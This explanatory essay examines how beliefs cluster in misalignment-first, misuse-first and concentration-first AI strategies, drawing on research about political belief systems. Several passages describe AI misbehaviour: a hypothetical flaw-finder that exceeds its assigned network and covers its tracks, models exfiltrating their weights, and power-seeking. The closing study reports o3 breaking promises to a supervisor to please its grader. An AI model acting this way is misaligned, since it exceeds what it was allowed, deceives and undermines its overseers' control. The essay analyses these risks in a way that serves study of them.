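# The bundles of belief behind misalignment-first, misuse-first and concentration-first AI strategies

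## Three dangers from AI, and what it means to put one of them first

People who want to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which danger deserves the most work. Some worry most about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Others worry most about misuse, in which a person or group uses AI to harm others, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Still others worry most about concentration of power, in which AI gives a small group, a company or a government lasting power that others cannot check.

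Each priority tends to come with further beliefs about how fast AI will advance, whose interests count and which institutions deserve trust. A belief bundle is a set of beliefs and values that the same people tend to hold together, whether or not one supports another.

### One tool, three dangers

Suppose a company trains an AI model to find software flaws that intruders could use to break into computer systems. It plans to sell the model to hospitals, banks and power grid operators so they can fix their systems before anyone attacks them.

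The model is misaligned if it acts on aims that nobody gave it. For example, a hospital asks it to check one network, and it finds a flaw, uses the flaw to reach machines outside the hospital, and covers its tracks, because its training happened to reward finding flaws and not getting stopped. In a case of misuse, a criminal rents the same model and asks for a way into the hospital's payment system, and the model does exactly as asked. Power can also become concentrated if only one company or government has the model, even if the model never misbehaves and no criminal gets near it. The owner knows ways into everyone else's systems, and nobody else can find the owner's weak points. The owner may never break into anything, but rivals, courts and voters still have to live with its ability to do so.

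*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, puts the border between misuse and misalignment in much the same place. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two dangers by which party has bad intent. In misuse it is the user, while in misalignment the AI system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. They use "knowingly" broadly, to include a model with something like an instinctive bias and a model that makes no attempt to hide what it does. If the flaw-finder crashed a hospital server because it had no idea the server was fragile, they would call that a mistake. They also warn that the areas overlap. For example,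 a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help smuggle out its own parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model.

Concentration of power fits this scheme badly. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as going against the developer's wishes, so neither term covers a company that uses its own obedient model against everyone else. Their category of structural risks doesn't cover this case either, because it is for harms that arise from the interaction of many parties with no single one at fault, and whoever deliberately seizes power is clearly at fault. (They do say that their areas are not exhaustive.) *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats concentration of power as a separate danger. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and lists five things a national security adviser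 should fear from it: the country's own hostile aims, terrorists who use its talents, a dictator or rogue company that uses it to dominate the world, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of rapid change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by contrast, groups risks in its table of contents under malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control is listed there as a malfunction, and concentration of power has no heading.

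The flaw-finder is realistic in late 2026. The strongest AI models work as agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little help, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They find and exploit serious software flaws, write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. In January, Amodei could report only the beginnings of progress in that field. Methods for making these models do what their developers intend are still imperfect. People disagree about how soon superintelligence will follow, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task.

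### What "first" means

Putting a danger first means giving it the most attention and effort, without denying the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, clearly put misalignment first. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology like electricity, are closer to misuse-first. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry's power, is closer to concentration-first.

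A danger can come first in this sense without being the soonest to arrive. In another essay Amodei writes that biological risks may follow soon and that serious autonomy risks, his term there for misalignment, may not be far behind. Someone could accept this forecast and still work only on misalignment, because they think it will do more damage when it comes or that the remedy takes longer to prepare.

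A priority can rest on several grounds, and Shah and colleagues use two. They leave out mistakes because they think severe harm from them is much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, given that ordinary safety engineering already handles such errors well. They leave out structural risks because an AI developer can do little about them, since they often call for new norms or institutions. A competition regulator could agree with every factual claim in the paper and still work full time on concentration of power. The regulator and the developer would then have different priorities, but they would disagree only if they held different views about where society as a whole should put its next researcher, law or million dollars.

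The choice of which danger to put first matters partly because work on one does not always help with the others. Some work does help with more than one. Monitoring a model's behaviour can catch both a criminal user and a misaligned system, and Shah and colleagues point out that techniques for training a model towards any chosen target also give regulators a means of regulating. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques, along with foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want something terrible, so a flaw-finder that perfectly obeys a hospital would obey a criminal too. They regard both misalignment and misuse as potentially catastrophic. They think some approaches to alignment could in principle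 avoid raising the risk of misuse, and they recommend robustness, methods for controlling models that may be misaligned, and above all good governance.

Preventing misuse can conflict with preventing concentration in a similar way. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders noticed this early. In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), they observed that the heads of OpenAI and Meta were asking for regulation against criminals and terrorists, and that such rules would be expensive to follow and so likely to protect the leading companies. Their suspicion about the executives' motives is hard to test, but the rules could have this effect whatever the motives. For example, a rule that only three vetted companies may hold the flaw-finder would keep it from most criminals but also concentrate control of it in those companies.

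### What a bundle contains

The beliefs in a bundle are of different kinds, and people argue about them in different ways. For example, a person's view on whether the company should release its flaw-finder to the public depends partly on factual beliefs, such as whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it. It also depends on standards of evidence, such as whether a laboratory demonstration of harm is enough to hold the model back or there must be real victims. Moral values matter because people must decide whose losses count and how much. Political attitudes matter because someone has to hold the model if the public does not, and people differ on whether they would rather trust a company, a government or nobody.

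Writers seldom separate factual beliefs, standards of evidence and political attitudes, and an essay meant to persuade need not. The opening pages of Amodei's essay contain a factual belief (powerful AI has a decent chance of arriving within one to two years, and a very strong chance within the next few), a standard of evidence (much stronger government action should wait for "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger") and a political attitude (regulations often backfire, so they should be simple and impose the least burden that does the job). A reader who finds the forecast convincing may also accept the attitude to regulation, though someone could share the forecast and want sweeping rules immediately.

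Standards of evidence are the easiest of the four to overlook, because differences in them look like factual disagreements. Amodei rejects the claim that training will inevitably make AI systems seek power, partly because models have turned out to be psychologically messier than the argument assumes. He also objects to its proponents' method, writing that they mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. Shah and colleagues, who find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, describe an "evidence dilemma", in which work on severe harms has to begin before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause them. They prepare for some dangers before these start to appear likely, but defer the more speculative ones, including new risks from superintelligence. Their standard is compatible with Amodei's, although it sounds more permissive.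 They are deciding what to research, which costs a laboratory some salaries, while he is deciding when a government may coerce people who doubt the risk, a decision that reasonably requires more proof.

Moral values divide people who agree on the facts. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, traces how effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reason, came to treat AI as its most pressing problem. The movement began with evidence-based giving to people in extreme poverty. Its leading thinkers then gave more moral weight to future people, and on that view extinction is worse than the deaths it causes, because it also prevents later generations from ever living. Longtermism is the idea that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Schneier and Sanders objected in 2023 that a dogmatic longtermist would willingly sacrifice the well-being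 of people alive today to prevent a prophesied extinction. They also quoted the historian David Brock, who calls such fears "wishful worries", problems that would be nice to have compared with the real agonies of the present. Brock's phrase mixes a value with a factual belief, because the worries are "wishful" only if the catastrophe is improbable.

Political attitudes towards AI don't follow party lines closely, at least in the United States. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, was looking for common ground with libertarian lawmakers on surveillance. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure that would have penalised states for regulating AI. Justen recounts that the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren were on the same side in the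 campaign before the vote. They came to that position from very different starting points, so a person's position on a single bill may not reveal their wider bundle of beliefs.

### How others have mapped the factions

Journalists and activists have sorted the debate into camps several times, but few of their camps correspond to a danger. Schneier and Sanders sorted it by vocabulary. Their "doomsayers" speak of safety and fear that AI will escape control, their "reformers" speak of ethics and fight present harms such as biased policing, and their "warriors" speak of national security. The warriors' fears include terrorists and criminals with dangerous technology, and losing a race with China. None of the three groups is defined by concern about concentration of power, although Schneier and Sanders hold that concern themselves. They say they agree with the reformers, and they propose tighter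 limits on corporate power and a publicly run AI project to compete with the companies.

eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide that the news agency AFP wrote in September 2026, sorts people by how fast they want to go. It has doomers, accelerationists who want to build as quickly as possible, and large technology companies that proceed with caution in between. On this scale the reason for wanting to slow down hardly matters. AFP puts Amodei among the doomers with Yudkowsky, and begins the section on doomers with the founders of OpenAI, who feared that AI would end up in the hands of Google. That is a worry about who controls the technology, which a map built around dangers would have filed under concentration. The reformers of 2023 have no camp of their own here, and neither do people who worry chiefly about misuse.

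*The AI Factions*, a guide for political organisers maintained by Kate Gage, director of the Higher Ground Institute, describes six factions and traces their money and alliances. Gage comes closest to identifying a faction that puts concentration of power first. The sixth group, the "AI Populists", defines itself by the question "who has power?", while the others start from what AI is. The AI Populists care about surveillance, deepfakes and job losses in their own right, but also use these issues to recruit people to demands about wealth and power. Gage also shows that the factions use the same words to mean different things. "Safety" means preventing extinction to the AI safety camp, preventing discrimination to the ethics camp and protecting children to Donald Trump's populist base, while the technology investors of the "Tech Right" see it as a disguise for rules that favour big companies.

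| Map | How it sorts people | Where misuse appears | Where concentration of power appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier and Sanders, 2023 | By vocabulary | One strand of the "warriors" | In the authors' own view |
| eNCA (text by AFP), 2026 | By preferred speed | No camp | Inside the "doomers" |
| Gage, 2026 | By beliefs, money and alliances | Partly among the AI Populists' issues | The AI Populists |
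| Justen, undated | By community and shared assumptions | Among the concerns of AI safety | A newer concern of AI safety |

Different writers sort the same people into different camps. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is placed among the warriors in 2023 and in AFP's cautious middle in 2026. Schneier and Sanders count Timnit Gebru, who studied bias in AI systems at Google, among the reformers, while Justen puts her in the ethics camp. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a forum post that divides the debate into three sides, instead places her in a cluster of "pragmatists" who worry most about AI and power. Sanders and Schneier (2026) also changed their own categories. By March 2026, in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, they were describing alignments within the American parties, which they thought Trump's executive order against state AI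 laws had made clearer.

Most of these maps show no faction for misuse, though it gets plenty of attention. Malicious use comes first among the risks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes misuse and crime among the risks that already show up more strongly in model capabilities and actual incidents. Misuse probably lacks a faction because factions form around disputes, and hardly anyone disputes that criminals will use AI. Organisation also matters. Justen, whose employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of the AI safety camp, counts a group as a tribe only if it has some community of its own, with events, funders or forums. The view of AI as a normal technology fails that test because nobody is running conferences or spending millions to spread it. A map of tribes will therefore miss a position that many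 people hold quietly and separately.

Hardly anyone calls themselves misalignment-first, misuse-first or concentration-first, and people often resent the labels that others give them. Amodei told a podcast in July 2025, "I get very angry when people call me a doomer" (Fortune, 2025), and AFP's guide called him one the following year. Mixed priorities are also common. Amodei's essay treats all three dangers as serious, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that two of them are severe. According to Justen, the AI safety camp broadened its nearly exclusive focus on extinction after 2023 to include job loss, engineered pandemics and AI-enabled concentration of power. Justen adds that views vary so much within each tribe that knowing a person's tribe is not enough to tell exactly what they believe.

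## When beliefs that travel together belong together

A person's tribe is still some guide to what they believe, and so is any single belief they hold. The political scientist Philip Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, called this predictability "constraint". If someone opposes expanding Social Security, the American public pension, an observer can guess that they also oppose steeply progressive income taxes. The more often such guesses are right, the stronger the constraint. This is static constraint, which is all a belief bundle needs. Dynamic constraint is how likely a person who gives up one belief is to feel that they must adjust others.

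### Where constraint comes from

Converse traced constraint to logic, psychology and social life, and thought logic mattered least and social life most. Logic rules out some combinations, such as wanting the government to spend more, collect less and improve its budget balance. But people notice a contradiction only if they think about the beliefs together, and American adults who wanted more government welfare services also tended to be more insistent on cutting taxes. Converse describes an experiment in which a researcher named McGuire scattered the parts of a few logical arguments across a long questionnaire for students, without pointing out how they fitted together. When the students answered it again a week later, their answers contradicted each other less, apparently just because they had met the questions in one sitting.

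Psychological constraint is looser. A broad view of human nature or society makes a set of positions seem to follow from one another, even though another group combines them differently. Converse's example is the Shakers, an American religious community whose members dressed plainly, stayed celibate, owned property in common and withdrew from politics. They also prized technology and built a prototype of the washing machine, which would surprise a visitor who knew the Amish and expected the Shakers to distrust machines too.

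Social constraint has two forms. People in the same position in society have similar interests and information, so they reach similar views. Beliefs also spread in packages, which a few people put together creatively and everyone else receives as natural wholes. Those who receive them may learn which ideas go together without learning why. Converse expected most Americans to know that Communists were atheists, but he would have been surprised if more than a quarter even tried to explain the connection.

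Converse was mainly contrasting ordinary voters with political elites, and people who write about AI strategy are more like the elites. They think about their beliefs often, so they probably contradict themselves less than voters do. But Converse found that elites experience their own sets of beliefs as logical, whatever holds them together, so the feeling that beliefs are logically connected is poor evidence that they are. For example, the American temperance movement, which campaigned against alcohol, came to look like a natural ally of the small-town Republican right. Some eighty years earlier, it had important allies on the urban left, who argued just as well from the same doctrine.

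### Five links between beliefs

Converse's psychological constraint covers both good and bad reasons for holding two beliefs together, so it helps to divide the links more finely.

The strictest link between beliefs, and a rare one in the AI debate, is entailment, where one belief cannot be true unless another is. For example, someone who believes that a company will build superintelligence by 2030, and that nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligence, has to accept that a company will build something uncontrollable by 2030.

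Two beliefs can also share evidence. If the flaw-finding model broke into a well-defended test network without help, that would be evidence both that a criminal could use such a model against a hospital and that a misaligned model could escape from its developer's computers. A person could still accept the first belief and reject the second, perhaps because they think the model will never have aims of its own.

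A shared value links beliefs about what to do. Concern for future generations gives a longtermist a reason to fund work against both AI-caused extinction and engineered pandemics. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might also fund both, but only if they thought the dangers were fairly close.

A shared standard of evidence can link beliefs about different subjects. For example, someone who wants to see real victims before supporting a law will be unmoved by forecasts of either AI takeover or AI-designed plagues.

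Finally, people may hold two beliefs because the people around them hold both. This reason, shared company, isn't always a bad one. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) defends the idea that people who trust their own side may have inferred that its members are more likely to be right. But shared company makes agreement weaker evidence. If eighty people hold a belief because they trust the same three writers, their agreement counts as roughly three opinions.

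### How two communities can create a correlation

Unrelated beliefs can look related when both are common in the same community. Suppose there are two communities of 50 people each. In the first, 80 per cent hold belief A and 80 per cent hold belief B, and the two are independent, meaning members who hold A are no more likely than other members to hold B. In the second, only 20 per cent hold A and 20 per cent hold B, again independently.

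| | Hold both | Hold only A | Hold only B | Hold neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First community | 32 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Second community | 2 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Everyone | 34 | 16 | 16 | 34 |

Half of the 100 people hold A and half hold B, so by chance we would expect 25 to hold both, but 34 do. The excess is 9 people out of a possible 25, so the correlation is 9 / 25 = 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation inside each community is zero, but a pollster who knew nothing of the communities could still predict B from A fairly well, because 68 per cent of the people who hold A also hold B, against 32 per cent of the rest.

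Larger bundles make the illusion stronger. With five beliefs of this kind, about 16 of the 100 people would hold all five, compared with three by chance. Nearly all 16 would come from the first community. They would look like a school of thought, even though none of the five beliefs makes any other more likely.

The communities may not have caused the pattern, because people may join a community for what they already believe. Suppose A is a good reason to believe B, and a forum attracts only people who have accepted both. Nobody could detect the link between A and B by comparing the forum's members, because they all hold both beliefs.

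Joining a community can also create a correlation between beliefs that were unrelated beforehand. Suppose that of 100 people, 25 hold both A and B, 25 hold only A, 25 hold only B, and 25 hold neither, and that everyone who holds at least one of the beliefs joins. Half of the members who hold A also hold B, but every member who lacks A holds B, because people with neither belief didn't join. The correlation among members is therefore −0.5. The same problems can affect surveys of AI experts, such as Severin Field's, if they pool several communities or draw on only one. Knowing what people believed before they joined would help a researcher separate the explanations.

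### The argument against trusting a whole package

If company can tie unrelated beliefs together, perhaps people who hold a complete package should trust it less. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You’re Right About Everything?* (2020), argues that they should. The argument concerns American politics and runs roughly as follows:

1. Many disputed political questions are unrelated, in that a view on one does not commit a person to a view on the others.
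2. People's answers nevertheless cluster into two opposing packages.
3. If one side is right about nearly all the disputed questions, the other side is wrong about nearly all of them.
4. Ignorance alone does not explain this, because people who guess between two answers are right about half the time. It is hard to find a realistic way of thinking that would lead people to the wrong answer on one unrelated question after another.
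5. So it is more plausible that neither side is right about everything, and that something other than the truth sorted people into the packages.

A person who holds either package whole should therefore be less confident in it.

The clustering of political beliefs is easy to show. Joshi uses data that Simon Cullen collected from 406 online participants, who rated nine statements on subjects such as abortion, guns and immigration. People who wanted a higher minimum wage also tended to think that the police unfairly target African Americans. The correlation was 0.44, about as strong as the one between height and weight among male college students. A single left–right dimension accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in answers to all nine statements.

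Joshi imagines giving the public a hard physics quiz to show why ignorance alone doesn't explain shared errors. The physicists' answers would cluster around the truth, and everyone else's would scatter. A second cluster of people who all gave the same wrong answers would need explaining. Sometimes one error explains the rest. An engineer who has the moon's gravity wrong will get every landing calculation wrong, but those errors all belong to one subject.

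The argument is easiest to resist where the questions are related. Joshi considers whether left-wing positions on wages, immigration and university admissions might all rest on the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, but replies that each position also depends on disputed facts. Someone could hold this view and oppose a higher minimum wage because they think it would cost the poorest workers their jobs. Joshi accepts that the problem shrinks as the number of independent principles falls, and disappears if one principle lies behind everything. The argument therefore does not apply to libertarians or Marxists, whose views might plausibly follow from a core principle. How strongly it applies to an AI bundle depends more on how many separate assumptions the bundle's conclusions need than on how many conclusions there are.

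Another reply is that one side has a moral sense that the other lacks. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that conservatives respond to loyalty, authority and sanctity much more than liberals do. A liberal could say that these concerns lead people astray on the questions that divide the parties, and a conservative could say that liberals overlook them. Joshi thinks this is the most promising reply, but notes that some of Haidt's survey questions may favour conservative examples. One of them is about whether chastity is an important virtue. A question about protecting the environment might have revealed a sense of sanctity among liberals.

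In *The Rational Partisan*, Brian Hedden argues that a side can be wrong on the disputed questions without being drawn towards error. Liberals and conservatives agree on many questions, such as whether slavery should be illegal, but people stop thinking of these as political because nobody fights over them. A side could therefore be right about most things and still be wrong about everything that remains in dispute. Hedden then describes a model in which some people think for themselves and others copy all their answers from a leader. Independent thinkers have a better than even chance of getting each question right. With ten questions and a 60 per cent chance on each, about 6 in 1,000 of them would get all ten right, while about 4 in 1,000 would give any particular set of answers with one mistake. In a large enough population, the largest group of independent thinkers who share the same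 answers is therefore the one that got every question right, while the copiers form groups that share their leaders' answers.

If there are two clusters, one of them is probably the truthful one, so a person at the centre of either has about a 50 per cent chance of being right about everything, far better than an independent thinker's 0.6 per cent. But unless they can tell which cluster is which, their confidence on each question that divides the clusters should fall from 60 per cent to about 50. On those questions, Hedden's model supports much of the caution that Joshi recommends. Hedden thinks direct evidence can show which cluster is right, and people should surely look there. The model also needs more people than a specialist debate may have, because only about two in 300 independent thinkers would get all ten questions right, too few to form a cluster. And its central assumption, that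 people who think for themselves do better than chance on every question, is less safe for a technology that nobody has built yet.

### Choosing a side before choosing the beliefs

In *The Myth of Left and Right* (2023), Hyrum and Verlan Lewis argue that the packages of positions in American politics come from group loyalty. In the Jack Miller Center's *An interview with Hyrum and Verlan Lewis*, they describe the theory they reject, which they call essentialist. People see that supporters of gun control also tend to want higher taxes on the rich, and infer that "one big issue" must connect the two. On this theory, a person takes a stance on the big issue, works out which policies follow, and joins the party that supports them.

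In the Lewises' social theory, people join a side first and take on most of its positions afterwards. *Busting the myth of Left and Right*, the Washington Examiner's review of their book, compares this to becoming a devoted fan of a sports team. On The Page 99 Test (2023), a blog where authors discuss a page of their own books, the brothers call social conformism the best explanation of why people agree on so many distinct positions. They also point out that the packages change. A review in Public Discourse recounts that protecting domestic industry from foreign trade was once a right-wing cause, then a left-wing one, and then right-wing again.

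The same review raises a good objection to the idea that loyalty decides everything. Before Ronald Reagan's presidency, most American evangelicals and conservative Catholics were Democrats or stayed out of politics, and many liked government intervention in the economy. They moved to the Republicans over abortion, school prayer and education. If loyalty decided everything, they would have stayed where they were and changed their minds about abortion. Instead they kept the beliefs they cared about most and adjusted their economic views later, and even that took years of Christian leaders giving them reasons to favour free markets. Public Discourse adds that a package of beliefs may change over the decades and still have some logic at any one time.

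The disagreement is partly about degree. Verlan Lewis has said that the brothers do not deny that people can reach their positions through a coherent philosophy. The economist Bryan Caplan, who interviewed the brothers for a podcast with Robin Hanson, considers the social theory 85 per cent true, while the brothers still say 100 per cent (Caplan and Hanson published the exchange). The history of the religious conservatives suggests a mixed account, in which one or two central beliefs lead a person to a group and the group supplies many of the others. For example, someone might join the AI safety camp because they fear extinction, and only then form a view on whether companies should let anyone download their models.

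Experiments can show how much a group might influence its members' beliefs. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,271 Democrats and Republicans and randomly divided them among ten "worlds", whose members knew nothing of the other worlds. Participants responded to up to 20 statements on unfamiliar subjects, such as whether to ban cryptocurrencies. In eight of the worlds, but not the other two, they could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with each statement.

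Where participants could see this information, the average gap between the parties was 21 to 29 percentage points, depending on how strongly people identified with their party, compared with about 10 points where they couldn't. On 13 of the 20 statements, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another.

The combinations of beliefs also varied between worlds. People who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely than others to think that life will be better in 100 years in two of the worlds, but more likely to think so in another. On average, the correlations between pairs of statements in one world explained only 3 per cent of the variation in those correlations in another. Much depended on who answered first. The gap between the parties among the first ten people to respond had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who followed. The answers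 people gave without influence predicted that later gap less well, with a correlation that the paper reports as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

In a second experiment, 2,310 people chose an explanation for their party's position and competed for $100 by predicting which party would agree with each statement before giving their own opinions. The worlds still diverged, but the first ten people mattered less than in the first experiment (a correlation of 0.42), and the opinions people formed without influence mattered more (0.69). Macy and colleagues think the tasks drew attention to the content of the statements.

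The experimenters chose issues on which people had few settled opinions, and they accept that religious and ideological commitments shape views on older controversies. People who work on AI strategy have often spent years reading long arguments, whereas these participants saw only a statement and a party's colour. But questions about advanced AI were once unfamiliar too, and a small number of writers took them up first. The experiments make it plausible that some AI beliefs ended up together by accident, though they cannot show which ones.

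### Four tests for a bundle

Beliefs can support one another even when a person holds them for some other reason, such as having copied them from a friend. The first of the four tests, derivation, concerns the beliefs themselves. The other three check people's behavior for signs that the beliefs are linked.

Two beliefs may belong together because one makes the other more probable. By Hedden's definition, A and B are unrelated if P(B | A) = P(B), meaning that learning A is true leaves the probability of B unchanged. The comparison should use only evidence about A and B themselves, not about who believes them. If superintelligence will arrive within a few years, it is more probable that companies will build it before anyone knows how to control it. But its arrival date is not evidence about whether future people matter as much as present ones. Probabilities are awkward to apply to moral and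 political beliefs, so one can ask instead whether A gives a reason for B, and what else a person would have to accept for that reason to work.

**Independent discovery.** If unconnected people reach the same package of beliefs, the likely reason is the content of the issues. In Macy and colleagues' experiment, participants in separate worlds had no contact with one another, and they formed different packages. This test is hard to apply to AI because so many people in the debate have read the same authors. The best evidence comes from people who reached their views before a community existed, or in a different field or country. Even they may share a source without knowing it, such as a popular film.

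We can test whether beliefs belong together by seeing whether the others change when someone drops one. Converse called a belief more central if it survives a conflict with another. For example, if a loyal party member turns against a policy they favoured because the party abandoned it, the party was more central to them than the policy. People who leave an AI community, or who stay but change their forecast, offer the same kind of evidence. This evidence is ambiguous, because someone who changes several beliefs at once may have found a flaw in a shared premise or may just have new colleagues. Someone who changes only one may have had separate, good reasons for the others.

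One test is whether the beliefs move together when new evidence arrives. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2020) gave people one of four newspaper opinion pieces or none. The pieces argued for less government in railways, taxes, veterans' healthcare and banking. In three samples with a combined 7,706 people, the pieces moved opinion on their own subject by 0.22 to 0.42 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions differ). Opinion on the other three subjects hardly moved, with a pooled effect about 1 per cent as large. The same was true of 2,181 congressional staff, journalists and other professionals, even though their opinions across subjects correlated more strongly than those of the other participants. So people's opinions on different subjects can be correlated (static constraint) with almost no tendency for a change in one to change the others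 (dynamic constraint).

Coppock and Green cite an exception, a study in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights also changed opinions on gay rights. A belief that does not change is not always a sign of conformity either. Someone who learns that spending on railways is wasteful has only weak evidence about spending on veterans' hospitals. The test is fair when the new evidence bears on both beliefs. If a model secretly copied itself out of a laboratory, for instance, people who fear misalignment should become more worried about both misalignment and the laboratory's security. They would have much less reason to change their minds about whether a government or a company should own the model.

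## Misalignment first: the case from alignment pessimism

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the most extreme case for putting misalignment first. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare's review of the book).

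Other pessimists arrive at the same priority but are much less confident that catastrophe will happen. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent. An existential catastrophe is an event, such as extinction or permanent rule by machines, that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. Carlsmith, a philosopher, worked at the time for Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving.

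### The argument in four steps

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies grow AI systems through training and do not design them.
2. A system that companies grow in this way will end up with aims that differ from the ones they intended.
3. A superintelligence with different aims would prevail over humanity.
4. Nobody gets a second try, because the first failure with a superintelligence would leave no one able to correct it.

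The argument needs another premise to explain why an AI with different aims would kill people. Whatever a capable agent is after, it can usually get more of it with more money, computers and control, and people might compete for these things or switch the agent off. It therefore has a reason to kill people even if it has nothing against them. Carlsmith relies on the same idea, which is why his title includes the term "power-seeking".

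The argument is conditional, so it doesn't predict when superintelligence will be built and would still hold if nobody ever built it. It doesn't depend on longtermism, since the deaths of everyone now alive would be bad enough. If the argument is correct, it also hardly matters which company or government builds superintelligence first.

Critics say that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out too much of the support for its argument. In *More Was Possible*, Collier writes that Yudkowsky and Soares never fully explain some of their premises and that some of their examples don't quite make sense. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that a book with that title should contain far more evidence.

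### Growing a system with the wrong aims

Engineers make a language model by arranging billions of numbers into a repetitive mathematical structure and running a procedure that adjusts the numbers whenever the output scores badly. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted" because engineers understand the procedure but can't tell from the finished numbers what the model will try to do.

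Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the trained part of an AI agent only makes predictions, and that the parts that set goals, plan and act are conventional software that engineers build and can interpret. This is a poor description of the agents of late 2026, in which conventional software passes messages and runs commands but the trained model chooses which commands to run.

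A better objection is that companies can still shape models they grow rather than design. Farmers never designed wheat, yet they got what they wanted by choosing which plants to sow. OpenAI has some evidence that it can do something similar. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes changes to its methods, from the mix of data in early training to the grading in later training, and finds the model better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised tasks. Pessimists reply that developers can select only for what they can see, and that a model, unlike wheat, may recognise that it is being tested. The same release gives them some support. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as better behaved in OpenAI's tests but harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting.

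Yudkowsky and Soares support their claim about aims mainly by comparing training to natural selection. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, and humans ended up wanting things that used to lead to descendants, such as sex. Once they had the technology, they used contraception to have sex without having children. A model might likewise learn to aim for whatever happened to accompany high scores in training, and a superintelligence could pursue that thing in ways its developers never rewarded.

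The comparison between human evolution and AI training is weaker than it looks, because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to turn into a desire. A language model learns about honesty and kindness from millions of documents before anyone starts rewarding it for them. Developers can build on these concepts, but a model can have a concept without being motivated by it, so there is no guarantee that the model will value honesty or kindness.

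The strongest objection is probably Carlsmith's, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He agrees that alien motives would be a serious problem in a system that judges everything by its long-run results and pursues the best result extremely hard. Even human-like motives with minor flaws could be disastrous in such a system. But he argues that developers don't need to build one. An AI system might have some very odd preferences and still stop when told to, refuse to steal, and have no plans for the next century. Carlsmith is thinking mainly of systems with intermediate abilities, which could help people make later ones safe.

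Pessimists can reply that customers will want agents with dangerous long-term goals. An agent that runs a business for a year has to pursue results over that whole year, and a company that sells agents for a day's work will soon want to sell them for a year's. Carlsmith's 2021 report partly supports this reply, since he thought it 80 per cent likely that there would be strong incentives to build systems that plan and understand power, if anyone could build them. His objection shows that companies could avoid the worst motives, which is enough to refute a claim of certainty, but it doesn't show that they will.

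### Models that learn to please the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured one way a model's aims can differ from its developers' intentions in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model could learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model act the same way.

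The researchers separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained one copy of the model on a set in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then wrote code in the style that its documents attributed to the grader, the model was putting the grader ahead of the users. Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and in most tests it correctly identified that party.

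They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more. The most worrying results came from a test in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding task. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. In the other set, these preferences are swapped.

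| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

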